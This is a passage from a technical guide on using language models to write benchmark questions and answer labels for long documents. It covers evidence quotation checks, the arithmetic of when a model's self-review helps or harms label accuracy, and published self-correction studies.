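Gill and colleagues made a more direct comparison. One of the two tests they used, CondaQA, is about the implications of negated statements, and the other, DROP, is about quantities. They ran five models on questions that people had written and on the valid questions from GPT-4 Turbo. The scores are accuracy for CondaQA and F1 for DROP, both in percent:

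| Tested model | CondaQA, people | CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo | DROP, people | DROP, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written questions. On DROP, the five models stayed in the same order. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and Llama fell from first to third. Self-bias is one possible reason, since GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, both come from OpenAI. However, GPT-4 Turbo itself gained only three points and dropped two places.

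The gap of around 20 points on DROP probably overstates the difference between human and model authors. DROP's human writers had to produce questions that an older model couldn't answer, but GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. Filtering questions this way makes them harder and, by the arithmetic above, can also raise the share of wrong labels. Gill and colleagues also kept only the model-written questions whose answers people agreed on. The passages were short and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for long documents or newer annotator models.

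Human reviewers may not notice that questions are too easy. When Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-technology researchers to choose between human-written and model-written questions, the researchers chose the model's slightly more often, though many pairs tied. They were judging how well each question fit the instructions, which simple questions do well.

YourBench, by Shashidhar and colleagues, used Wikipedia pages to recreate seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The result on difficulty was the opposite, with models scoring lower on the new questions than on the originals. The originals may be easier partly because models have seen them in training. Flawed questions also lower scores, so a lower score doesn't prove that the new test is harder in any useful sense.

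They also compared how the two versions ranked the models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 1.00 for scores averaged over all subjects, but only 0.30 for the 56 individual pairs of a model and a subject. The 1.00 is based on only seven averages, and models that differ widely in ability are easy to put in order. For someone choosing between two similar models for anatomy questions, the agreement between the two versions would be much closer to 0.30.

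Majurski and Matuszek ran a larger comparison with 12 existing datasets, mostly of short passages. When they pooled questions from five annotator models, the rank correlation with human-written questions was 0.91 for multiple choice but only 0.61 for open-ended answers, the format that many long-document benchmarks use. For open-ended questions, the correlation was 0.85 with Gemma 3 27B as the annotator and 0.43 with GPT-4.1, which is generally the stronger model, so a model that answers questions well evidently doesn't always write good ones.

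### Wording and position in the document

Too much detail can make a question easy. In Majurski and Matuszek's study, the model-written questions were mostly longer than the human-written ones, because the prompt asked for everything needed to understand them. Some annotator models included too much detail, and the tested models scored unusually well on their questions. Nearly every model scored close to 100% on the questions GPT-4.1 mini wrote, which makes a test useless for comparing them. In CondaQA, however, the human-written questions tended to be significantly longer than the model-written ones.

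Questions can also borrow too many words from the text. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025) compared an instructor's exam questions with ChatGPT questions that had passed the instructor's checks. ChatGPT's questions were closer to the textbook's wording, with an average similarity of 0.21 against 0.14 for the instructor's. Students still scored lower on ChatGPT's questions (74%) than on the instructor's (83%). Borrowed wording is more likely to help a model tested on a long document, because the model can find the right passage by looking for the same words.

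Models' questions also tend to call for different kinds of answers than people's do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared questions written by people and by models about the same kinds of texts in *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?* According to The Decoder's report on the study, about 44% of the models' questions called for a detailed explanation, while people more often asked for plain facts. The models' questions also needed longer answers. Such answers are harder to score because a judge model has to compare two explanations instead of two names.

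The evidence is mixed on which parts of a document the questions come from. Zhang and colleagues found that people wrote questions mostly about the beginning of a text, while models covered it more evenly. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3.3 drew too many questions from the beginning and the end, but it tested only three documents, with 20 questions per model per document.

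*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the words in peer-review questions came from the first page of the research paper. The share was 55% for Qwen2.5-32B, 28% for human reviewers, 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17% for o3. So a strong preference for the first page seems to be a weakness of particular models, and the two stronger ones didn't have it. But these were critical questions about a paper's methods and claims, and benchmark questions may follow a different pattern.

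Benchmark authors can largely control which parts of a document their questions cover. Majurski and Matuszek split documents into sections before generating questions, even when a model could have read the whole document at once, because this spreads the questions out. However, each question then tends to depend on a single section, which is a poor fit for a test of reading across long documents. With a fact table, the question writer has even less influence on where the questions fall, because the list of attributes already limits them to certain parts of each report.

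## Making the model quote the evidence for each label

Evidence recall links each label to the document rather than to the fact table. A person checking a label can start from the quoted passage instead of searching the whole report.

When a script produces the label by sorting a column, there is no model at that step to quote the evidence. The extraction step has to supply the passages instead, with one stored next to each value in the fact table, so a label that ranks 11 companies needs 11 passages.

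### One label, three checks

The prompt asks for the label, the supporting passages and the document each passage comes from. Three checks follow:

1. Does each passage occur in that document? A program can answer this.
2. Does it support the label? This takes a model or a person.
3. Are the passages sufficient, so that a reader who had nothing else would arrive at the same label?

Suppose the annual report of Alder, one of the invented companies from earlier, contains these sentences:

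- "Revenue for the year ended 31 December 2024 was $4.8 million."
- "Revenue for the previous year was $4.1 million."
- "Orders rose by $1.5 million in 2024."

The question is how much Alder's revenue rose in 2024, and the correct answer is $0.7 million. Here is one version that passes all three checks, followed by one that fails each:

| Label | Passages the model gives | In the report? | Support the label? | Sufficient? |
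|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 million | Both revenue sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $4.3 million | Both revenue sentences, but with $8.4 million for 2024 | **No** | – | – |
| $1.5 million | The sentence about orders | Yes | **No** | – |
| $0.7 million | Only the 2024 revenue sentence | Yes | In part | **No** |

The label in the last row is correct even though its evidence fails. If only the third check fails, it makes sense to ask the model for more evidence before discarding the question.

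Whoever does the second and third checks should see only the question, the label and the passages. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up their judge model this way to test answers about clinical guidelines. A judge that can see the whole document could find the missing 2023 figure there and pass the incomplete evidence.

### Matching the quotation to the text

Exact matching often fails for harmless reasons. Converting a PDF to plain text can split a word across two lines or change the quotation marks, and a model may correct these when it copies a sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore also accepted two looser kinds of match. One ignores capital letters and small differences in symbols and formatting. The other lets the model leave out the middle of a passage if it marks the gap with an ellipsis. The second is riskier because the omitted words could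 change the meaning, as "excluding discontinued operations" would.

YourBench matches quotations even more loosely. For each quotation, a program finds the most similar stretch of the source chunk and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, based on how many characters would have to change to make the two identical. It averages the scores for each question's quotations and keeps the question if the average is above 0.85. Shashidhar and colleagues chose this threshold empirically, as a compromise between removing unsupported questions and keeping good ones.

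For financial reports, that threshold is too low. The first Alder sentence has about 60 characters, and changing $4.8 million to $8.4 million alters only two of them, so the false quotation scores about 0.97 and passes. Averaging the scores can also let a made-up quotation through. If a question has three perfect quotations and a fourth that the model made up, which scores 0.5, the average is 0.875 and the question stays in.

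Both problems are easy to fix. The program can use the lowest score instead of the average, and it can require numbers, dates, units and words like "not" to match exactly. It can also replace the model's quotation with the matching text from the document before anyone judges whether that text supports the label. The judge would then read "$4.8 million" next to a label calculated from $8.4 million.

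The program also has to search the right document. In a bundle of eleven financial reports, a fragment like "$4.8 million" could easily appear in several. It's safer to have the model quote a full sentence or, for a table, the row with its column heading and unit.

### Quoting before or after the answer

Asking for the quotation before the label can help, because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. If the quotation comes first, the model can base the label on it, whereas a model that gives the label first may choose a passage to fit it. The benefit is probably smaller for models that reason at length before they answer, since they may settle on a label before writing out either. When the label already exists, for example because a script produced it, the quotation has to come afterwards.

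The measurements don't settle which order is better. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) includes a post-hoc setting, in which the evidence is matched to an existing answer, and the effects were opposite for two models. Compared with the baseline, Gemma's F1 for citing the right documents rose from 36.6 to 43.4, but its F1 for citing the right snippets fell from 28.8 to 20.9. Qwen's document F1 fell from 58.1 to 49.3, while its snippet F1 rose from 6.2 to 24.2. These figures measure the citations, not the accuracy of the answers. An author could try both orders on a few dozen labels with the annotator model they plan to use.

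LongBench Pro offers some support for finding evidence afterwards. In one of its tasks, the tested model has to name the parts of a document that support a given summary sentence. Models averaged 63.5 on this task, but below 55 on answering questions and on writing summaries. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding the evidence for a result than at producing a result from evidence. However, they scored the three tasks with different measures (F1, multiple-choice accuracy and similarity to a reference summary), so the gap between 63.5 and 55 doesn't mean much by itself. The task also uses sentences that the document supports, while an annotator model will sometimes be looking for evidence for a false label.

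### What the checks catch and miss

| Error | Example | Caught? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The label gives a revenue of $8.4 million, which isn't in the report. | Yes, with exact matching of numbers | The program can't find the passage. |
| Wrong document | The label for Alder uses a sentence from Birch's report. | Yes, if the program searches only Alder's report | The sentence isn't there. |
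| Unsupported inference | The label treats a rise in orders as a rise in revenue. | Usually | The passage is real, but the judge can see that it's about orders. |
| Wrong year or unit | The label uses the 2023 column, or reads thousands as millions. | Often not | The number is real, and the heading that would expose the mistake may be outside the quotation. |
| Later correction | Page 12 gives $4.8 million, but a note on page 70 restates it as $4.6 million. | No | The quotation is genuine and supports the label. |
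| Omitted list item | The label names four of the five loss-making companies. | No | All four have good evidence, and nothing prompts a search for the fifth. |
| False "not stated" | The label says the report doesn't give the number of employees, but an appendix does. | No | No single passage can prove that something is absent from the rest of the document. |

The errors that the checks miss outright all depend on text the model didn't quote. Finding them requires going back to the document, so the annotator model reads it a second time to look for them.

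This affects which errors remain in the answer key. Suppose 60 of 1,000 labels are wrong, 30 because the model invented a value and 30 because it left an item off a list. If the checks catch 25 of the invented values and the author corrects them, the error rate falls from 6% to 3.5%, but omissions now make up 30 of the 35 remaining errors, up from half. Omissions are more worrying because they systematically lower the scores of the models that read most thoroughly.

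### Does asking for evidence make the labels more accurate?

Evidence recall might also improve the labels directly, by making the model look at the text before it answers. Wang and colleagues write that it "significantly" improved accuracy in Loong, but they give no figure and no comparison with labels produced without it. We can't infer its effect from the quality of Loong's final labels either, because they also went through self-review and a manual check.

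There is a controlled comparison for answering questions, which is a similar task. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *L-CiteEval*, split texts of up to 48,000 tokens into numbered chunks. They had the same models answer questions with and without citing the chunks they relied on. The table gives recall, the share of the reference answer that appeared in the response, in percent:

| Model | One document, no citations | One document, citations | Several documents, no citations | Several documents, citations |
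|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8 | 68.1 | 55.0 | 68.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 66.9 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.0 |

Citing helped most when there were several documents, and it helped the two small models far more than GPT-4o. Part of the gain could come from longer answers, which tend to contain more of the reference answer. Length can't fully explain Llama's gain, because its precision on several documents also rose, from 4.5% to 7.7%. GPT-4o's precision fell slightly, from 11.1% to 10.3%, so its two-point gain in recall may come only from longer answers.

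Tang and colleagues also examined attention in the two small models, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the output. The more relevant chunks a model attended to, the more correct citations it gave, with correlations of about 0.75. When the models didn't have to cite anything, their attention picked out the relevant chunks less well. This fits the idea that requiring citations directs a model's attention to the relevant parts of the input.

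All three models are from 2024, and they cited chunk numbers, which is easier than copying a passage. Benchmark authors normally use the strongest annotator model they can get, and the strongest model here gained almost nothing. On this evidence, the better reason to require quotations is that they make labels easier to check. Authors could measure the direct effect of quotations on their own benchmark by labelling the same documents with and without them and comparing each set of labels with a human-checked sample.

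### Real quotations that prove too little

Strong models now copy text reliably. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. They then measured the share of claims that had a genuine quotation, and the share whose genuine quotations supported every detail:

| Model | Genuine quotation | Full support | Full support after a search for better quotations |
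|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Almost all of Claude Opus 5's claims (97.7%) had at least partial support, so the usual problem was a quotation that covered only some of the details. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues searched the sections the model had already read for passages that supported the whole claim, and found them for about three-quarters of Claude Opus 5's failed claims. Its score was therefore low mostly because its quotations were incomplete, not because the guidelines didn't support its claims.

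An author who discarded every label with incomplete evidence would lose many correct ones. Questions that need several passages would probably be affected most, and they are the ones most worth keeping in a long-document benchmark. Asking the model for more evidence before discarding a label avoids much of this loss. Benchmark labels should also have complete evidence more often than these clinical claims, because a label is often a single figure, while a sentence of medical advice can contain several details.

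*DocScope* shows the same gap among correct answers. The tested model has to give the pages it used, draw boxes around the relevant regions, state the facts it took from them and then answer. Of the questions GPT-5.4 answered correctly, only 29% had a complete chain of evidence, while 52% had partly reliable evidence and 19% had completely unreliable evidence. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of complete chains of all the models tested.

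The standard is strict, and a badly drawn box can break the chain without casting doubt on the answer. But the problem wasn't limited to boxes, because on pages that GPT-5.4 had correctly identified, only 59% of the facts it stated were consistent with the evidence that people had marked. So an annotator model may give a correct label with the wrong evidence, and a check of the evidence will then reject that label.

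When models in *DocScope* found the right place but got the facts wrong, the main cause was misreading tables, charts or scanned text. Text matching is of limited use for catching these errors. A bar chart may contain no sentence to quote, and if the software that converts a scanned page to text reads 4.8 as 8.4, the model's quotation will still match the faulty text. Someone has to check such labels against the original page.

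Older models had trouble producing usable evidence for very long texts. NovelQA asked four models to answer questions about whole novels and give the supporting evidence. GPT-4 compared this evidence with the annotators' and scored its correctness, relevance and sufficiency from 0 to 100. Across the three scores, GPT-4 averaged 31.7, Claude 2.1 averaged 25.0, and two smaller open-weight models averaged below 10.

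These scores are out of date, and they understate what those models could do. Each model had to answer all the questions about a book in one session, and many responses scored zero, possibly because the models stopped following the instructions. GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens, but the average novel had over 200,000, so some of the evidence was in text it never received. Some of the annotators' "evidence" was also reasoning in their own words, which no quotation could match closely. An annotator model that handles one chunk and one question at a time avoids most of these problems.

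### XL-DocBench's evidence records

*XL-DocBench* (2026) keeps much stricter records. It has 1,519 questions about professional documents, with up to 2,303 pages per question. Models proposed the questions, answers and evidence, but experts with access to the full documents then marked the pages and quotations that count as evidence. Each question comes with its answer, these pages and quotations, and a rule for deciding whether a response is correct.

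The models proposed far too much evidence, an average of 9.1 pages per question, while the experts marked 2.3. This is the opposite of the problem with the clinical quotations, but it is just as unhelpful to a checker, who has to read nine pages to find the two that matter. It also shows that testing whether the evidence is sufficient isn't enough, because a model could pass by citing half the document.

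One way to deal with this is to test whether each piece of evidence is necessary. When generating questions, the *XL-DocBench* pipeline selects several chapters or sections that should all be necessary for the answer. It removes them one at a time, and a judge model checks whether the question can still be answered from the rest. If it can, the pipeline drops the question. The test only covers whole chapters and sections, so it can't identify the exact pages. But the same method would work for quotations. If the label still follows from the others after one quotation is removed, that quotation wasn't needed.

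The rules for correct responses depend on the type of answer:

- **Whole numbers** have to match exactly.
- **Decimals** come with a unit, a rounding rule and a tolerance.
- **Text answers** come with a list of accepted alternative names.
- **"None"** is the label when the documents don't support an answer. It comes with an explanation of which required condition is missing.

No quotation can prove that "None" is the right label. The explanation can't prove it either, but a checker can use it to decide what to look for. To check that Alder's 2022 revenue isn't in the report, for example, the checker can search for that year and read the few pages where a five-year summary would normally appear. "None" is the answer to 218 of the 1,519 questions (about one in seven), so these labels matter to the overall score.

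The unit and rounding rules also guard against mistakes that can occur even when the quotation is genuine. If the record for Alder specifies "US dollars, millions, one decimal place", a checker has to find out whether the table was in thousands. But this precision is useful only if the scoring program applies it. The simplified scoring code published with *XL-DocBench* accepts any numeric answer within 5% of the label, which contradicts the rule that whole numbers have to match exactly. Under that code, $4.6 million would count as correct for a label of $4.8 million, and so would the year 2023 for a label of 2024.

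## Having the model review its own labels

In self-review, the annotator model goes back to the document to find and correct errors that its quotations don't reveal. Two benchmark papers from 2024 tried this with GPT-4o and reached opposite decisions about it.

Wang and colleagues kept the model's review of its own labels for Loong, but they don't report how many labels it changed or how many of those changes were right. Lee and colleagues dropped the review for ETHIC because GPT-4o often rejected correct answers, but they give no figures either.

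Both decisions may have been right, because the value of a review depends heavily on how accurate the labels were to begin with.

### When a review helps

A review can turn a wrong label into a right one, or a right label into a wrong one. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of wrong labels that it turns into right ones. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of right labels that it turns into wrong ones. If a is the share of labels that were right before the review, then:

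accuracy afterwards = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

The first term is the right labels that survive, and the second is the wrong labels that get repaired. The review gains (1 − a)r and loses af, so it helps only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means:

r/f > a/(1 − a)

If 70% of the labels are right, the right-hand side is 2.3. If 96.5% are right, it is 27.6, so the reviewer has to be about 28 times as likely to repair a wrong label as to spoil a right one. Here is what one reviewer, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a repair rate of 60%, does to 1,000 labels in each case:

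| | 96.5% right at the start | 70% right at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels before | 965 | 700 |
| Right labels spoiled | 48 | 35 |
| Wrong labels repaired | 21 | 180 |
| Right labels afterwards | 938 | 845 |

Accuracy falls from 96.5% to about 93.8% in one case and rises from 70% to 84.5% in the other. The reviewer is equally good in both, but most labels in the more accurate set are already right, so it wrongly changes more labels than it corrects.

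This could explain why the two teams disagreed. ETHIC's labels came from short chunks and, without review, had an F1 of 95.2% to 99.0% against human labels. If we treat F1 as roughly equal to accuracy, a reviewer with a repair rate of 60% would need a false-alarm rate below 2.2% to improve labels that are 96.5% right, and below 0.6% for labels that are 99% right. Each Loong label involved about eleven documents, and GPT-4o wrote some answers freely, so Loong's labels may well have been much less accurate before review. If so, the same GPT-4o could have improved Loong's labels while damaging ETHIC's.

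But neither paper measured f or r, and Wang and colleagues don't give the accuracy of their labels before the review. The review prompts may also have differed in quality, or the review may have damaged Loong's labels too and the later human check hid the damage.

Another disadvantage of ETHIC's labels was that they were lists. If a chunk contains eight names and the reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of correct names, about 8% of correct lists will lose at least one name. The false alarm rate is much lower per name than per list, so the accuracy in the formula has to refer to the same unit as the two rates.

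Reitich (2026) uses the same formula in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that it permits only a low false-alarm rate when accuracy is high. When 95% of answers are right, a false-alarm rate above 1 in 19 (about 5.3%) makes the review harmful even if it repairs every error.

### Reviewing more than once

The condition is equivalent to a < r/(r + f). The right-hand side is the *break-even accuracy*, and a review improves the labels only if their initial accuracy is below it. The reviewer in the table has a break-even accuracy of 0.60/0.65, or 92.3%.

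If both rates stay the same, repeated reviews move the labels' accuracy towards this value, whether it starts above or below. Labels that start 70% right are 84.5% right after one review and 89.6% after two, while labels that start 96.5% right fall to 93.8% and then 92.8%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes the same pattern for models that revise their answers over many rounds, with accuracy approaching a fixed limit and the remaining gap shrinking by a constant factor each round.

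In practice the rates probably change, because the errors left after one review are those the model is least able to fix. This makes a second identical review even less worthwhile.

A different prompt can change the limit, but it usually makes something else worse. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to repair wrong ones, and found a trade-off between the two when the prompt changed. Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious will probably increase both repairs and false alarms, and when labels are already very accurate, the extra false alarms easily outweigh the extra repairs.

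### What experiments on self-correction found

The experiments below used arithmetic, reasoning puzzles, short texts and images rather than long documents, so they are only indirect evidence about labels for a 100,000-token bundle of reports.

The best-known early result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023). According to Reitich's account of it, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school maths problems, but had only 183 right after reviewing its answers without outside feedback. Only nine answers had been wrong, so GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones, depending on how many errors it repaired. Its false-alarm rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%. Even if it had repaired all nine errors, a false-alarm rate above 4.7% would have lowered its score.

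Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* According to Song's summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), they found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

Both results are history as far as the models go. For newer models, the most useful measurements are in Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They had five models answer questions and then revise their own answers without outside help, and they report how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Both rates follow from those figures:

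| Task | Model | Right before | False-alarm rate | Repair rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Logic formulas | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | 99% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 24% | 14% | 37% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 7% | 22% | 76% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9% | 95% |
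| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 88% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 37% |

In every row, the starting accuracy was below the break-even accuracy, so the review helped. But some gains were tiny. Gemini 3 Pro gained about one percentage point on the multiple-choice reasoning questions, which could easily be chance.

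If these rates carried over to labels that start 96.5% right, only the reviews of logic formulas would improve them. That assumption is doubtful because both rates depend on the questions. Right answers to easy questions are presumably easier to confirm, so a strong model may raise fewer false alarms when checking a short passage than it does on hard reasoning. But Gemini 3 Pro's break-even accuracy on the open-answer questions was only 95% despite a very low false-alarm rate, because it corrected so few of its errors.

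The logic formulas stand out because their answers are easy to check. Finding values that make a long formula true can be very hard, but checking a proposed set of values takes only one pass through the formula. Stav and colleagues also had two judge models rate how checkable the answers were for each sub-task of the reasoning benchmark. The more checkable sub-tasks tended to gain more from a review, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

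Some labels for long documents are easy to check in this sense. To confirm that Alder's revenue was $4.8 million, a model only has to find one line in a report. But confirming that a list of loss-making companies is complete takes about as much work as making the list, so there's no reason to expect a review to work as well there as on the logic formulas.

No one appears to have published both rates for a strong 2026 model reviewing its own labels for long documents. Measuring them wouldn't be hard, since it requires only a set of human-checked labels from before and after the review.

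### Noticing an error and fixing it

A label can still be wrong after the model reviews it, either because the model missed the error or because it found the error and replaced the label with another wrong answer. Better instructions for finding errors won't help much if the model mostly fails at fixing them.

In one test, Huang and colleagues used the true answers to tell GPT-4 which of its solutions to revise, so it didn't have to notice its own errors. Its score rose from 191 to 195 out of 200. Because it revised only wrong answers, it couldn't spoil any right ones, so it must have fixed exactly four of its nine errors. Knowing where the errors were made the review useful instead of harmful, but GPT-4 still left five unfixed. Song reports in a later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), that Kamoi and colleagues also attribute most of the problem to models not noticing their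 errors.

Detecting errors and correcting them don't always go together. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors, about an eighth of GPT-3.5's share, but it corrected 29.1% of them against GPT-3.5's 26.8%. A model can correct more errors than it detects because it can redo a problem and get it right without ever having flagged the original answer. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models at 94%, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. This may be because an accurate model's remaining errors are the hardest ones.

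The same study also had models point to where they thought an error was before correcting it. This lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. A wrong guess about where the error is may keep a model from looking anywhere else.

In long documents, how hard it is to detect an error compared with fixing it probably depends on the type of error. If the annotator model copied 8.4 million instead of 4.8 million, the label is trivial to fix once the model detects the mistake. If the model left a company off a list, it can detect the omission only by finding the missing company, which also gives it the correction. Evidence checks are worst at catching omissions, and whether the model's own review catches them depends almost entirely on whether its second reading is more thorough than its first.

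### Same conversation or fresh session

The simplest way to run a review is to ask "Please check your answer" in the same conversation, where the earlier answer appears as the model's own. Alternatively, the author can open a new session and present the label without saying where it came from.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how much a model's ability to correct an error depends on whose error it is. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, keeping everything else the same. The *blind spot* is the share of a model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is its own. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%.

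The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could correct the same errors when a user had made them, so they had the necessary knowledge.

Two other results suggest that the problem is smaller for current models and for real reviews. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on their own errors. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 56.7% right to 90.2%, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. When the error was in the models' own answer, Tsui didn't ask them to review it, and they were just continuing a sentence. An explicit request for a review might work much as "Wait" does, though Tsui didn't test that.

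The planted errors also make a fresh start look more helpful than it is. Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model often can't recognise an error it made itself, even when the error is attributed to someone else.

Song's *Cross-Context Review* compares actual reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs of each. The table scores the reviewer's complaints against the planted errors:

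| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The only clear difference is that a fresh session beat a second review in the same session. It didn't clearly beat a single review in the same session, since the 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage, but Song later found that it came from one of the three runs, and also excluded a run whose records looked unreliable. Another weakness is that the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, and a program matched complaints to errors partly by keywords from a Korean list.

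Song's follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reuses these reviews and gives a better reason to open new sessions. A single fresh review found 27.1% of the planted errors on average, while two fresh reviews together found 42.7%. Someone still has to deal with the complaints from both reviews, most of which don't match a planted error.

A fresh session takes almost no extra effort, so it's a sensible default, especially for a second review. But the evidence gives little reason to expect much improvement from it when the annotator is a reasoning model.

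### Showing the label or asking again

A reviewer who sees a label may simply agree with it. The alternative is to hide the label, have the model answer the question again, and compare the two answers.

Reitich measured how strongly an answer can influence a model that sees it. Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and got 83.8% right. It then solved them again while seeing worked solutions from Mistral, another small model, which got only 34.6% right on its own. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers, got only 10 of its 173 right ones wrong, and rose to 85.2%. Seeing another model's solutions can therefore raise or lower accuracy depending on their quality, which the model can't reliably judge.

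Extra material can make a model's revisions worse even when the task stays the same. In another of Reitich's tests, a model revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them when given only the program and the task, and 100 when also given supporting material from another model.

These experiments used small models and other models' work, so they don't measure the effect of showing a strong annotator model its own label. But they support hiding the label where the budget allows. Answering again also helps with lists. A reviewer who sees four loss-making companies has to decide to look for a fifth, while a model that makes the list from scratch might find it anyway. The author can then compare the two lists and check only the items that appear on just one.

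This method misses errors that both answers share. If the model misreads a table heading the same way each time, asking again won't expose the error, and even a different model may make the same one. When the answers differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is right, so the author still needs a way to decide.

### The whole document or the quoted passage

The reviewer also needs a text to check the label against, either the quoted passage or the whole document. Reading only the passage takes less compute, but the reviewer can't find omissions or later corrections that way. If it reads the whole document, length becomes a problem again.

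No one seems to have compared self-review using the full text with self-review using only part of it. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4o reviewed "the original text", but don't say whether it received all eleven documents at once or only the relevant ones. ETHIC's annotation worked on one chunk at a time, and reviewing a chunk could at least catch any name missing from that chunk's list.

Without measurements, it makes sense to choose the text the model sees based on the type of error being checked for. The quoted passage, along with its table headings and units, is enough to check whether a number supports a label. Checking for omissions requires another pass through the document in chunks. It helps to ask a narrow question about each chunk, such as "Does this section report a loss for any company that isn't on the list?" If there is no such company, the model can just answer "no" and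 doesn't have to produce or defend a long answer.

### Rewriting or flagging

In Loong, GPT-4o could correct the labels it judged wrong. A more cautious option is to have the model only flag suspicious labels and let a person decide.

In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o as the annotator on six datasets of images and short texts. A reviewing model, either GPT-4o itself or one of five others, estimated the probability that each label was wrong. People then corrected the labels rated most likely to be wrong, up to a limit equal to the number of wrong labels in the dataset.

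Two of the datasets have yes-or-no answers, one about whether tweets are ironic and one about radiology images. With only two possible answers, rewriting a flagged label means switching it, so Lin and colleagues' counts also show what would have happened if the reviewer had rewritten the labels itself:

| | Irony | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Labels right before the review | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-4o flags, and the label switches automatically | 59% | 74% |
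| GPT-4o flags, and a person corrects | 79% | 87% |
| Best other model flags, and the label switches automatically | 68% | 76% |
| Best other model flags, and a person corrects | 84% | 88% |

GPT-4o's flags would have lowered the accuracy of the irony labels by seven points if the model had acted on them alone, but they raised it by 13 points when a person decided whether to change each flagged label. A false alarm takes the person a little time to check, and the correct label stays in the answer key. In the formula, f is zero when the person always decides correctly, so any repair rate above zero improves accuracy.

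The drawback is that people had to look at about a third of the labels in both datasets. GPT-4o's flags were better than random picks, but the difference was small for irony, where 591 of 967 flags were false alarms, compared with an expected 640 for random picks. In radiology, 123 of 283 flags were false alarms, compared with an expected 198.

The experiment also compares self-criticism with criticism by another model. On the radiology questions, GPT-4o found 160 of its own wrong labels, and the five other models found between 149 and 170. On irony, GPT-4o found only 376, while the best other model found 512. Lin and colleagues conclude that another model usually makes the best critic, but that self-criticism is competitive on most datasets. Their comparison slightly favours the other models because it picks the best of them after seeing the results, which an author starting a new project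 can't do.

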